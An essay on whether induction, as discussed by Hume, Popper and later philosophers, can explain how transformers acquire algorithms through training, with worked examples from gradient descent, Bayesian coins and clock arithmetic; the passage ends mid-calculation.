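# Whether induction can explain what transformers learn to do without being programmed to do it

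## The apparent contradiction

Induction is reasoning or learning that goes from observed cases to unobserved cases or to a general rule. Someone who has seen a thousand white swans reasons by induction when they expect the next one to be white or conclude that all swans are white. The evidence guarantees neither conclusion. Europeans had seen only white swans and assumed that all swans were white until they found black ones in Australia. David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that no number of observed cases logically entails a rule about the rest, and philosophers still disagree about what follows from this. Inductivists hold that observations can still yield knowledge, or at least probable knowledge. Karl Popper, a twentieth-century philosopher of science, held that knowledge grows without induction, through guesses and attempts to refute them. His view is called critical rationalism,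 and the physicist David Deutsch is a prominent living defender.

Machine learning seems to contradict Popper. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, starts out full of random numbers, is trained on an enormous number of examples, and ends up able to translate, write programs and do arithmetic, without anyone having written down how it should do these things. Nielson and Elton (2021), in *Induction, Popper, and machine learning*, asked whether the field's success means that Popper was wrong. Masrani, in *An exchange with Bruce Nielson*, a critique of their paper, asked more bluntly whether Popper disproved machine learning or machine learning disproves Popper.

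The puzzle rests on three claims.

1. Induction cannot produce new knowledge.
2. Training a transformer is induction from examples and nothing more.
3. Trained transformers contain knowledge, in the form of working algorithms, that their designers did not put there.

Any two of these claims can be true together, but not all three. If training is only induction, and training leaves knowledge in the network that was not there before, then induction has produced new knowledge. This argument depends on two unstated assumptions. The first is that the knowledge arose in training and did not merely pass into the network from the people who wrote the training text. The second, which several of the replies below dispute, is that "knowledge" means the same thing in the first claim as in the third.

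### What programmers write and what they leave open

A transformer that handles text takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words in numerical form, and estimates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "the capital of France is", a good model gives "Paris" a probability near 1 and almost everything else a probability near 0. A program around the network then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again, building a long answer one token at a time. LeCun and Manyika (2026) touch on why this suits language in *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation. LeCun says that nobody can predict exactly which word will follow, but the number of possible words is finite, so a system can assign a probability to each of them, which it can't do with video.

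A transformer computes its output from its input using only arithmetic. The numbers representing the tokens pass through a stack of layers, and in each layer an operation called self-attention compares the tokens with one another, so the numbers for "bank" come out differently when "river" is nearby. The layers multiply by numbers called weights and add the results. Large models have billions of weights. The same code behaves differently with different weights, and with random weights it produces gibberish.

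Programmers write the architecture, which sets the order of operations and the number of layers. They also write an error measure, a formula that compares the output with the right answer and returns a single number. For next-token prediction, the usual formula is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives an error of about 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. Programmers also write the training loop and choose the data, but they do not write the weights.

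Nielson and Elton describe the typical training loop. The programmer starts with random weights and chooses settings such as the step size. The code measures the error, calculates its slope at the current weights, uses the slope to try to move to better ones, and repeats these steps until the error stops falling. The programmer then repeats the process with other settings. Such code contains nothing about France, verbs, or how to carry a one in addition.

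Language models usually go through further training after this, which matters for the claim that training is induction "and nothing more". As LeCun describes it, the model produces many outputs and people rate them, or, if the outputs are programs or mathematical proofs, a computer can run and check them instead. The system then adjusts its weights so that good outputs score higher. An answer that the model generated and a checker marked is not an example in the way that a sentence from a book is, so the claim is most plausible for the earlier stage, predicting the next token.

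### One step of training

The smallest possible case has one weight, w, and the rule y = wx. There is one training example, x = 1 and y = 3, and w starts at 1, so the rule predicts 1 instead of 3. The error, measured as the square of the difference, is (1 − 3)² = 4.

To lower the error one has to find out which way to move w. As a function of w the error is (wx − y)², and the slope of that function is 2x(wx − y), which here comes to 2 × 1 × (1 − 3) = −4. The minus sign means that the error falls as w rises. Gradient descent, the usual training method, moves the weight against the slope, by an amount that depends on a step size the programmer has chosen. With a step size of 0.1:

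new w = 1 − 0.1 × (−4) = 1.4

The rule now predicts 1.4, and the error is (1.4 − 3)² = 2.56. The slope is now −3.2, so the next step moves w to 1.72, where the error is about 1.64. Each step closes a fifth of the remaining gap between w and 3, so after ten steps w is about 2.79 and the error is below 0.05.

Training a transformer repeats this calculation many times, with one slope for every weight. Each repetition adjusts all the weights at once, usually based on the average error over a batch of examples.

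This process brings the weight close to 3, a number that comes from the example and is not in the code. With the example x = 1, y = 5, the same code would produce a weight near 5. The code does fix the form y = wx, which no example can change.

### "Without being explicitly programmed"

The field's stock phrase refers to that division of labour. Introductions to machine learning often define it as the field that "gives computers the ability to learn without being explicitly programmed", and credit the definition to Arthur Samuel, an IBM researcher who wrote a program that learned to play checkers. Annotators at Fermat's Library, a website that hosts papers with readers' notes, credit him with it in their notes on Samuel (1959), *Some Studies In Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*.

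The sentence is not in the paper's body, conclusions or notes. According to the biographical page *Arthur Lee Samuel*, it is a paraphrase that everybody cites. Samuel made the more guarded claim that programming computers to learn from experience should eventually remove the need for "much of this detailed programming effort". In a 1962 essay, which the blog post *Arthur Samuel and the ‘Frontier of Automation’* (2021) quotes, he imagined an automatic test of how well the current weights perform and a mechanism that alters them to improve performance. He concluded that a machine "so programmed" would learn from its experience. In both the paper and the essay, a person programs the machine to learn.

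A behaviour is not explicitly programmed when nobody wrote the rule that produces it, although people wrote the procedure by which the system learned it. A rough test is to train the same code on different data. The programmers did not specify any behaviour that changes.

By this test, Samuel had programmed most of his checkers player explicitly. He wrote the rules of the game, the search several moves ahead, and a list of 38 features of a board position that might matter for winning. The program used 16 of them at a time, multiplied each by a coefficient and added the results to score the position. Samuel himself fixed a further term, for being ahead in pieces, because it defined the program's task. The program chose among the listed features and set the sign and size of their coefficients. To do this, it compared its score for a position with the score it got by looking further ahead, and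 treated the difference as an indication of error. In one series of tests, many of the coefficients turned out after 13 or 14 games to have started with the wrong sign.

Samuel answered the objection that a learning program should invent its own features by saying that nobody had yet devised a satisfactory way to do this. He thought another approach, inducing behaviour in a randomly connected net by reward and punishment, was a long way from practical use. Transformers descend from that approach. Their designers supply no list of features, so the part that nobody explicitly programmed is far larger than it was in 1959.

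A year after the checkers paper, Samuel seemed to retract much of this. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, had been warning that machines might escape human control. Samuel replied that a machine is not a genie and that, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* presents the remark as industry pushback against Wiener's rhetoric. Taken at face value, Samuel's remark denies that a trained machine can contain anything its makers did not supply.

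But the abstract of the checkers paper describes the correct signs and relative weights of the features as "unknown and unspecified". Samuel could not have put in numbers he did not know, so he put in a way of finding them. If "put in" covers everything that fixes the outcome, his remark is true, and it is equally true of a transformer, whose weights follow from the code, the data and the random numbers used in training. The claim about transformers concerns only whether the designers knew the rule and wrote it down, and on that point Samuel's own program is a counterexample to his remark.

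### Which claim to give up

Most people who work in machine learning would reject the claim that induction cannot produce new knowledge. Nielson and Elton quote the textbook version of the opposite view, Tom Mitchell's "inductive learning hypothesis": a rule that fits a large enough set of training examples well will also fit unobserved examples well. Deutsch, in his essay "Creative blocks", says that deriving theories from repeated experience by induction is impossible. On the forum thread *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, a commenter argued that information is either built into a brain or predicted from past experience, and asked what else learning could be. Popper would answer that this leaves out guessing, since a guess need not be inborn or follow from past experience.

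Masrani accepts both Popper's philosophy and the description of machine learning as inductive. He relies on a passage in *Realism and the Aim of Science* in which Popper accepts "inductive machines — of a certain kind". Popper imagined steel and copper balls coming out of a pipe, one every second, in an order arranged by the builder of this small world. For instance, steel balls might always arrive in threes. The machine has detectors for metal and colour, it can count and take averages, and its builder has adjusted it to the kind of law it will meet, though not to the particular law. Popper agreed that such a machine can detect regularities and so learn from experience. It succeeds because somebody made a world in which a simple inductive rule works, and induction cannot establish whether that rule would work in any other world.

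Masrani concludes that machine learning is no threat to Popper, because people choose datasets on which induction will succeed. This argument narrows the ban on induction. It still rules out using induction to show that induction's own conditions hold, or to prove a general law from instances, but it no longer rules out the possibility that a machine learns a regularity by induction without being told about it. Masrani's phrase "carefully curated datasets" also fits some systems better than others. The developers of a language model filter their text, but they did not arrange the regularities of English as Popper's builder arranged the balls.

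Nielson and Elton instead reject the description of training as induction. They argue that gradient descent creates knowledge as biological evolution does, by trying out variants and keeping the better ones, though they allow that deep learning may be a mixture of this and statistical induction.

The remaining claim is that trained networks contain knowledge. People usually deny it because predicting is not explaining. Habaraduwa (2024), in *Inductive Models for Artificial Intelligence Systems are Insufficient without Good Explanations*, grants that neural networks are effective at approximating complex functions but objects that they often lack explanatory power. LeCun says predictive systems in science need not explain anything to be accurate and fast. For Masrani, machine learning is a tool and does not theorise. Anyone who counts only explanatory knowledge, knowledge of why something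 is so, can therefore accept without contradiction that induction produces no new knowledge and that training is induction.

Nielson and Elton define knowledge-creation much more broadly than Deutsch does. They too regard most statistical models as predictive heuristics, but they count any process that improves variants by selection as creating knowledge. They class gradient descent as such a process, so changing a weight from 1 to 1.4 would seem to qualify.

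Face recognition is their best evidence that training produced something the designers lacked. Nobody knows how to write a really good face recogniser by hand, but deep learning produces one. This shows that the network has an ability the programmers could not have spelled out, but not that it runs an algorithm rather than relying on a vast patchwork of stored cases. Showing that it runs an algorithm requires examining its internals, as researchers have done with small transformers that learned to add numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock.

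### Three things "explain" could ask for

Suppose the one-weight network has finished training and its rule is approximately y = 3x. The rule y = x + 2 fits the only example just as well. The network learned y = 3x because the programmer gave it a form that can multiply x by a number but can't add a number to it.

Why the rule works on new cases is a separate question. For x = 2 it predicts 6, which is right if the process that produced the example triples its input, but wrong if the process adds two, since the answer is then 4. The training run would have been identical in either case, so no account of the run alone can explain the rule's success. Mitchell's hypothesis that a good fit will carry over to new cases concerns this question, as does Popper's remark about worlds that suit the machine. Computer scientists use the theory of "probably approximately correct" learning to work out how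 many examples a learner needs before its rule will probably be nearly right, typically assuming that the new cases come from the same source as the old ones. Gilbert Harman introduced the idea to philosophers in a series of lectures, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory*.

This network computes its answers by multiplying by three, which anyone can see from its weight. A transformer's weights are just as open to inspection, but there are billions of them, and nobody can tell what procedure they carry out just by looking.

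Answering one of these questions doesn't necessarily answer the others, as a different version of the checkers program shows. Samuel had the machine store board positions with their scores and look them up when they recurred, a method he called rote learning. He understood how this worked because he had written the lookup himself. With some 53,000 stored positions, the program played very good openings and recognised most won and lost endings many moves ahead, but its middle game had hardly improved. Samuel estimated that it would need at least twenty times as many positions to improve its middle game significantly. The version that stored only coefficients soon played a good middle game.

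## The claim that induction cannot produce new knowledge

The claim that induction cannot produce new knowledge can mean three things. The first is that observations never entail a general rule, and that nobody can justify inferring the rule from them without assuming what they set out to prove. The second, which is stronger, is that observations cannot even make a rule more probable. The third is that no procedure leads from data to a new idea, so someone has to guess a rule before data can bear on it. Hume gave the classic argument that inferring rules from observations lacks a justification. Popper accepted that argument, and he also denied that evidence makes rules probable and that minds extract rules from data.

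Justifying a rule is different from arriving at one. A gambler can arrive at the winning number without any justification, and a chemist can have excellent evidence for a formula that came to her in a dream. Miller, one of Popper's closest collaborators, notes in *Machine Guessing*, a defence of Popper, that philosophers usually credit this distinction to Hans Reichenbach, although it goes back to William Whewell in the nineteenth century. Hume's argument and the arguments about probability concern justification. The puzzle about transformers is how they arrive at rules, and only the claim that a guess must come first concerns that.

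### Hume's dilemma

People expect the next loaf of bread to nourish them because earlier loaves did. Hume asked what reasoning leads from the earlier loaves to the next one. He thought this reasoning would need the premise that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, which philosophers now call the Uniformity Principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* reconstructs his argument in eight premises, which run as follows for the bread.

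1. Every argument is either demonstrative, like a proof in geometry, or probable, meaning that it relies on experience.
2. The step from earlier loaves to the next one presupposes the Uniformity Principle.
3. A demonstrative argument establishes only what nobody can deny without contradiction.
4. Denying the Uniformity Principle involves no contradiction, since the course of nature might change. So no demonstrative argument establishes it.
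5. Any probable argument for the Uniformity Principle presupposes that principle.
6. An argument may not presuppose what it is meant to establish. So no probable argument establishes the principle either, and by premise 1 no other kind of argument exists.
7. Without an argument for the principle, no chain of reasoning leads from the earlier loaves to the next one.
8. Without such a chain of reasoning, the expectation about the next loaf has no justification.

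The argument depends mostly on premise 5. Nature has always been uniform so far, but anyone who treats that as evidence about the future is already assuming that the future resembles the past.

Some scholars doubt that Hume held premise 8. Don Garrett and David Owen read him as making only the psychological claim that people do not reach such expectations by reasoning. Most readers have nevertheless taken Hume to be a sceptic about induction. Some philosophers reject premise 8 themselves and look for a weaker kind of justification that needs no chain of reasoning.

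Popper recast the argument as an infinite regress. A principle of induction is not a truth of logic, so it has to be a claim about the world. Justifying it from experience requires an inductive inference, which needs a second principle to justify it, and the second principle needs a third, and so on. Norton (2024), in *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism*, explains that Popper preferred a regress to a circle because he feared that logicians would dismiss the circular version as faulty self-reference, like the sentence "This sentence is false".

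Even if Hume and Popper are right, the one-weight network still learns to triple its input, and it will be right about new cases if the process that produced its example also triples its input. Hume's argument shows only that nobody can give a non-circular reason to expect the process to keep tripling. A rule can be correct without such a reason, so the argument doesn't limit which rules a machine can learn.

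### What Hume put in the place of reasoning

Hume accepted that people infer unobserved cases from observed ones. "I know in fact, that it always is inferred", he wrote, in a passage that *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (Martin, Prim and colleagues, 2026) quotes at length. He wanted to know why people make this inference, and his answer was custom, or habit. Someone who has always found flame together with heat can't help expecting heat on seeing a flame, just as they can't help loving a person who has been kind to them. Hume regarded this as a natural instinct and suggested that it might lead to fewer mistakes than reason, which he thought slow and prone to fallacies.

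Hume's account is therefore hard to use as support for the claim that machines cannot learn by induction. He described a mechanism that turns repeated cases into an expectation without any argument. Training is similar in outline, because gradient descent changes the weights without starting from the premise that nature is uniform, or from any other premise.

According to Miller, Hume excluded induction from logic but kept it in psychology, while Popper excluded it from both because he thought learning by repetition was impossible as well as unjustified.

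### Can evidence make a rule more probable?

Hume's premises 3 and 4 rule out a proof that the next loaf will nourish, but they do not obviously rule out a proof that it will *probably* nourish. Many philosophers and statisticians have looked for such a proof in probability theory.

Take a bag of ten coins. Three have heads on both sides, four are ordinary, and three have tails on both sides. Someone draws a coin without looking at it and tosses it. Let h be the hypothesis that the coin is double-headed, which amounts to a general rule, that every toss of this coin lands heads. Let e be the observation that the first toss lands heads. Before the toss, the probability of h is 0.3. The probability of e is 0.3 for the double-headed coins plus half of 0.4 for the ordinary ones, which makes 0.5. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives:

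P(h given e) = P(e given h) × P(h) / P(e) = 1 × 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6

A single observation has doubled the probability of a general rule. Bayesians treat learning from evidence as revising probabilities in this way, and they regard such increases as the closest thing to an answer to Hume's problem of induction.

Popper raised several objections to this answer. According to *Popper's falsification and corroboration from the statistical perspectives* (2020), he held that a general law has a probability of zero before any evidence comes in. Evidence changes a probability by multiplying it, so no evidence could raise it above zero. But probability theory does not require laws to start at zero. Even an infinite list of rival laws can be given the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which are all above zero and add up to 1. Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that weighs every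 program consistent with the data, gives programs starting weights in a similar way.

Another of his objections is harder to answer. If two hypotheses both entail the evidence, the evidence cannot change the ratio between their probabilities. For example, if the hypotheses start at 0.3 and 0.1 and the evidence had a probability of 0.5, Bayes' rule doubles both, to 0.6 and 0.2, and the first is still three times as probable as the second. Popper called this result "shattering". Martin and colleagues illustrate it by adapting his example about swans. One hypothesis is that all swans are white, and the other is that all swans are black except in Raleigh, North Carolina, where they are white. However many white swans a birdwatcher counts in Raleigh, the ratio between the two hypotheses stays the same.

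*Proof of the impossibility of probabilistic induction* (2021) concludes from this that probabilistic induction is impossible, since evidence can never favour a sensible generalisation over a perverse one that fits equally well. This goes too far. The result does show that something other than the evidence must rank the rules that fit it, as do the no-free-lunch theorems of computer science and Nelson Goodman's riddle about predicates. But it doesn't show that the ranking must be a bad one. Evidence still eliminates the rules that conflict with it, and it can change the ranking of theories that make different predictions, as Newton's and Einstein's did about the bending of starlight that astronomers measured in 1919. A machine will end up with the true rule if its built-in ranking puts that rule ahead of the others that fit; otherwise it won't, even with more evidence of the same kind.

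Popper also thought that scientists should not seek highly probable theories. "It will rain somewhere next year" is almost certain but almost worthless, while a forecast of four millimetres of rain in Paris next Tuesday is worth having because it could easily be wrong. This is a fair point about which theories are worth proposing, but it has no bearing on whether evidence can make an improbable theory more probable.

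### The Popper–Miller argument

In *A proof of the impossibility of inductive probability*, published in *Nature*, Popper and Miller (1983) accepted that evidence can raise the probability of a hypothesis but denied that any of the increase is due to induction.

They split the hypothesis h into two statements that together are equivalent to it. In the case of the coin, these are:

- "h or e": the coin is double-headed or the first toss landed heads.
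- "h or not-e": the coin is double-headed or the first toss landed tails.

Anyone who has seen the toss land heads can deduce "h or e", so that part of the hypothesis needs no induction. "h or not-e" is the least one has to add to the evidence to get h. It is another way of saying "if the first toss landed heads, the coin is double-headed". Popper and Miller took it to be the whole of what h claims beyond the evidence. If induction works, they reasoned, seeing heads ought to make it more probable. The probabilities move like this:

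| Statement | Before the toss | After heads | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| h | 0.3 | 0.6 | +0.3 |
| h or e | 0.5 | 1.0 | +0.5 |
| h or not-e | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.2 |

"h or not-e" becomes less probable. Before the toss, the statement would be true if the coin landed tails, which had a probability of 0.5, or if the coin was double-headed, which had a probability of 0.3. Its total probability was therefore 0.8. Once the coin lands heads, the statement is true only if the coin is double-headed, which now has a probability of 0.6.

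The fall always equals (1 − P(e)) × (1 − P(h given e)), which for the coin is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. This product is positive unless the evidence was already certain or makes the hypothesis certain. The changes in the probabilities of the two parts always add up to the change in the probability of h. Popper and Miller concluded that evidence supports only the part of a hypothesis that can be deduced from the evidence, and counts against the rest. They called this "completely devastating to the inductive interpretation of the calculus of probability" (quoted by Martin and colleagues).

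Nobody disputes the arithmetic, but most critics reject the claim that "h or not-e" is everything in h that goes beyond e. The prediction that the second toss will also land heads follows from h. It doesn't follow from e, because an ordinary coin can land heads and then tails. It doesn't follow from "h or not-e" either, because that is true of an ordinary coin that lands tails twice. Deriving the prediction requires combining e with "h or not-e". So h has a consequence that goes beyond the evidence but isn't contained in "h or not-e".

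Before the first toss, the probability of this prediction was 0.5. After the first toss lands heads, the coin is double-headed with probability 0.6 and ordinary with probability 0.4, so the probability that the second toss will land heads rises to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. This is a plain case of learning about the unobserved from the observed.

Philosophers have almost uniformly rejected the split, mainly because of consequences of this kind, according to Intellectual Mathematics' *The Popper-Miller argument against probabilistic induction*, a hostile but careful web essay. Miller (2023) accepts the logical fact on which the objection rests, observing in *Logical Content and Its Malcontents* that two statements together have consequences that follow from neither alone, unless one already follows from the other.

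Popper and Miller answered the objection in 1987. As Intellectual Mathematics quotes them, they granted that the facts were "of course as stated" but held that the objection "misses its mark", because it does not give a case in which evidence raises the probability of a statement that has no deductive connection to it. The two coin tosses are deductively connected, since "the first toss lands heads" and "the second toss lands heads" each entail that at least one of the two tosses lands heads. Popper and Miller also challenged believers in induction to find a better account of what goes beyond the evidence, and a few philosophers took up the challenge.

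This answer sets a condition that no favourable evidence could meet. *Deduction, Induction and Probabilistic Support* points out that two statements are deductively independent in this sense only if the falsity of one guarantees the truth of the other. For heads on the first toss to be independent of heads on the second, tails on the first would have to guarantee heads on the second. Seeing heads on the first toss would then remove that guarantee, so it could never make heads on the second more probable. If induction means support without any deductive connection, then positive inductive support is impossible by definition, and the proof shows nothing about learning from experience.

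*On the Alleged Impossibility of Inductive Probability* (Eells, 1988) disputes the idea that the evidence gives "purely deductive" support to "h or e", without challenging the split itself. The evidence entails "h or e", so the statement's probability becomes 1 once the evidence is known. But the size of that increase depends on the statement's earlier probability, which logic doesn't determine. Eells gives two cases with identical logical relations between hypothesis and evidence. In both, the probability of "h or not-e" falls by 0.2. In one case the probability of "h or e" rises by 0.3, so the hypothesis gains 0.1 overall. In the other it rises by only 0.1, so the hypothesis loses 0.1. Logic alone therefore can't explain why the same evidence raises the hypothesis's probability in one case and lowers it in the other.

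Comparing the mixed bag with a bag of ten ordinary coins supports the same point. With the ordinary coins, heads on the first toss leaves the probability of heads on the second at 0.5, while with the mixed bag it becomes 0.8. The logical relations between the tosses are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the coins in the bag.

Dunn and Hellman's reply works less well. They divided the increase in a mirror-image way and reached the opposite conclusion. *On a Recent Objection to Popper and Miller's “Disproof” of Probabilistic Induction* (2022) objects that their pieces do not measure support for parts of h.

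Whether the increase is called inductive does not affect how well a program can bet on the second toss. The figures of 0.6 and 0.8 follow from the rules of probability, which Popper and Miller accept, and a program that bets by those figures will do well with such bags.

### Can science do without inductive support?

If evidence never supports a theory, scientists must be doing something other than gathering support when they test one. According to Popper, a scientist proposes a bold theory and deduces predictions from it that could turn out false. If a prediction fails, it follows deductively that the theory is false. If the predictions succeed, the theory is "corroborated", which means only that it has survived testing so far. Popper didn't think this showed that the theory was true or even probable.

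Norton thinks that Popper gave the most honest response to Hume available in the 1930s. Popper accepted Hume's argument and tried to do without induction altogether. Bertrand Russell instead tried to rescue induction with a set of postulates about the world, some of which later physics made look quaint. Reichenbach compared the scientist to a man fishing in unknown waters, who can't know whether there are any fish but had better cast his net.

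Norton thinks the attempt failed because science does not work that way. He looks at two sciences that had to defend themselves in public. The US National Academy of Sciences defended evolution against religious critics by arguing from fossils, anatomy and DNA to the theory. It said the evidence was so strong that scientists no longer question whether evolution has occurred. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change grades its findings on a scale from "exceptionally unlikely" (0 to 1 per cent probability) to "virtually certain" (99 to 100 per cent). Its 2021 report uses the word "falsifiability" once in nearly 2,400 pages.

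Even Einstein, Popper's model of a scientist who invites refutation, only partly fits the account. In 1913, he and Michele Besso calculated how much of a known anomaly in Mercury's orbit an early version of general relativity could explain. The theory explained 18 of the 43 seconds of arc per century. Einstein is not known to have criticized the theory because of this result, and he kept its basic equations for another two years.

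These examples show that scientists rely on inductive support and are confident in it. They don't show that this confidence is justified, which is what Hume asked about, and Norton doesn't claim that they do. His answer is the material theory of induction, which holds that no universal rule of induction exists and that facts about a particular subject license the inferences people make within it. A chemist can generalise about the melting point of a pure metal from a few samples, because samples of a pure metal are alike in that respect, but nobody should generalise about human height from a few people. Popper's machine for predicting steel and copper balls fits this view well, since a fact about its small world explains its success. An obvious objection is that someone must have learned the licensing facts by further inductions. Norton holds that Hume's problem, as Russell, Reichenbach and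 Popper understood it, cannot arise without a universal rule to justify.

He also presses an objection from the philosopher Wesley Salmon about prediction. Governments need to know whether it is rational to act on a forecast of global warming. If the only support for the theory behind the forecast is that nobody has refuted it yet, they have little reason to act.

Miller wrote *Machine Guessing* before Norton's paper appeared, but it replies to this kind of criticism. He accepts that no theory is ever justified but denies that this makes science irrational. He thinks scientists are rational in so far as they look for errors in their guesses and discard those that fail. Their guesses are still positive claims about the world and may be true. Popper wrote that there can be no good reasons to expect a theory to succeed in practice, but Miller denies that relying on a theory is therefore irrational.

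This is consistent, but it doesn't give Salmon what he asked for. A government that asks why it should act on the tested theory, instead of an untested one that predicts cooling, learns that the tested theory has survived more criticism. If past survival is no reason to expect future success, it is hard to see why the government should therefore act on the tested theory. Norton's argument is stronger on this point, though his own theory has to explain where the licensing facts come from.

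Nearly all of this dispute is about how to assess theories that someone has already thought of. Norton remarks that "induction" once also covered discovery, as in John Stuart Mill's methods for finding causes, but came to mean only justification in the twentieth century. Miller quotes a 1982 book on inductive logic whose author called the idea that induction is a way to reach hypotheses "grotesque" and doubted that anyone still held it. Machine learning has brought back the older meaning, because training produces a rule that the model didn't have at the start.

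### Does a guess have to come first?

Early in his career Popper left it to psychologists to explain how new ideas occur to people. Later he argued that repetition could not produce them. Miller sets out the reasoning with the example of a pigeon that pecks a round red button on the left side of its cage and receives food. To learn from this, the pigeon has to connect some type of action with some type of outcome. It might connect food with red buttons, round buttons, buttons on the left or pecking in the morning. The experience fits all of these, and nothing in it marks one of them as the pattern to generalise. A hundred experiences would leave the same problem, because they would always be alike in many respects. Even a pigeon born expecting *some* regularity would not know which one to expect.

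Miller therefore argues that the general idea must come before the experience. Animals inherit some expectations, and imprinting, in which a newly hatched bird follows the first suitable thing it sees, is an extreme case. The rest are guesses, and experience can rule out a guess but cannot suggest one. Miller accepts that experience matters to learning, and that what children hear determines which language they learn.

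The first half of this argument is sound, and the one-weight network illustrates it. The network could learn to multiply but not to add, because a programmer had fixed the form of its rule in advance. The number 3, however, came from the example, so "a guess must come first" is true of the rule's form but misleading about the number.

Deutsch writes in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* that Bayesian updating cannot generate novel guesses and can only "fine-tune—or, at best, choose among—existing ones". He is discussing how early humans learned from one another. Someone who watches a neighbour cut a groove in a piece of wood and gather dry kindling has to guess what the neighbour is trying to do, and revising probabilities will not produce that idea if the watcher has never had it. Deutsch extends the claim to all new knowledge, which he thinks people create by conjecture and criticism.

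This is correct as a statement about Bayes' rule. Suppose somebody slips a trick coin into the bag, one with a mechanism that makes it alternate strictly between heads and tails. Once the coin has landed both ways, a program whose only hypotheses are double-headed, ordinary and double-tailed coins will assign a probability of one to its being ordinary. More tosses won't change that, because the program gave the alternating coin a probability of zero by leaving it out, and Bayes' rule can't raise a probability of zero.

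But a programmer can easily include a rule without thinking of it. Suppose the programmer tells the program to consider every coin that repeats some fixed block of up to 20 heads and tails. That takes one line of instructions and covers 2,097,150 blocks, nearly all of which no one has ever considered. If the trick coin follows one of them, then after 40 tosses every block that still fits predicts the same future, so the program can correctly predict every later toss, even though the programmer never knew how the coin would land.

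Whether the program chose among existing guesses depends on what counts as existing. If a guess exists only once someone has thought of it, the program did not choose among existing guesses, and Deutsch's description doesn't fit it. If a guess exists as soon as a definition covers it, the program did choose among existing guesses. But then such a choice can lead a machine to a correct rule that its makers did not have, and the claim doesn't rule that out.

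Miller could accept this result. He allows for procedures that people have "guessed to be congenial to the task", and deciding to look for repeating blocks is such a guess. On his account, the programmer made the conjecture and the machine worked out the details, so he regards learning machines as possibly impressive engineering that sheds little light on the problem of induction. But someone who wants to know where the block came from will be more interested in the details.

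The claim does rule out a machine finding a rule outside its hypothesis space, the range of rules it can consider. If a coin lands heads only on tosses whose number is prime, the program will find that no block fits, but it cannot look for a different kind of rule, so somebody else has to think of one. How serious this limit is depends on how much the hypothesis space contains. It is easy to say what is missing from two million repeating blocks. A transformer's designers fix its hypothesis space indirectly, as the coin programmer did, by choosing an architecture and a number of weights, but nobody has a list of the procedures those weights can carry out.

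## What it means for a network to have learned an algorithm

Machines that give the same right answers can be running different algorithms. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 9 + 5 makes 2. Each of the two numbers can be anything from 1 to 12, so there are 144 possible questions. One machine looks up the question in a table with 144 entries. Another starts at the first number and counts forward, returning to 1 after 12. A third adds in the ordinary way and subtracts 12 if the total is above 12.

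These machines compute the same function, meaning they give the same answer to each question, but they use different algorithms, or step-by-step procedures. Someone who tries only 50 of the 144 questions can't even be sure of the function, because a machine might answer some of the other 94 incorrectly.

A learned algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that a trained network carries out although nobody programmed it to. Anyone who claims to have found one has to say what intermediate results the network produces, where it stores them, and how it gets from one to the next.

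The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, since nicknamed Blockhead, that imitates intelligence by looking up its replies in an enormous table. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe a common view of language models as real-world approximations of Blockhead. They think studies of what happens inside the models have made this view increasingly untenable, although they accept that models also memorise some training text word for word.

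A network that reliably gets new questions right must be doing more than looking up answers in a table of training examples, because the table has no entries for those questions. But testing it on new questions can't distinguish the counting machine from the subtracting one, since both get every question right. A psychologist might tell which method a person uses by timing their answers, because counting on 11 hours takes longer than counting on 2. A transformer carries out the same number of operations on 9 + 2 as on 9 + 11, so researchers have to examine its internal numbers instead.

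### The objection that everything runs every program

Some philosophers doubt that there is any fact about which program a physical object runs. Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system implements every program of a simple kind. John Searle wrote that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules matched the program's structure.

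Suppose a calculator adds 9 and 5 on a 12-hour clock by going through the states "9 and 5", "14" and "2", while a stone in the sun warms from 15 to 16 to 17 degrees. Someone can pair 15 degrees with "9 and 5", 16 degrees with "14" and 17 degrees with "2", and say that the stone has added 9 and 5. If such a pairing is enough to show that something has carried out an algorithm, the claim that a transformer has learned one is true but uninformative.

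The usual answer is that a program also determines what would have happened in other circumstances. Given 9 + 6, the calculator would have ended at 3, but the pairing doesn't determine what the stone would have done. Someone could draw up a new pairing for every question, but they would need to know the answers first, so they, not the stone, would be doing the arithmetic. The calculator also responds predictably to interference. If an engineer changes the 14 in its memory to 15 halfway through, it ends at 3.

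Researchers apply the same test to networks by stating which internal numbers hold each intermediate result, removing or altering those numbers, and checking whether the output changes as it should if the network uses the claimed algorithm. Beckmann and Queloz describe a case from Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers had found a pattern of internal activity, called a feature, that appeared when the model processed text or images about the Golden Gate Bridge. When they fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. This suggests that the feature affected the model's output and was not just a side effect of processing such material.

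A network's failure after a part is removed is, on its own, weak evidence that the part implements the algorithm. A calculator can't add without its battery, but the battery doesn't contain the algorithm for addition. Stronger evidence comes from keeping only the parts thought to implement the algorithm, or from replacing a part's output with the values the algorithm would produce there. If the network still works, the proposed algorithm correctly describes what those parts contribute to the task.

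### Adding on a circle

Anyone who can read a clock can add hours by adding angles. Each hour takes up 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. Their sum is 420°, a full turn plus 60°, which is the position of 2.

A network can do this without storing any angles. It represents each hour by two numbers, the cosine and the sine of its angle, which give the position of a point on a circle. Hour 9 becomes (0, −1) and hour 5 becomes (−0.87, 0.5). School trigonometry has formulas that combine these into the cosine and sine of the total angle:

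cosine of the total = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

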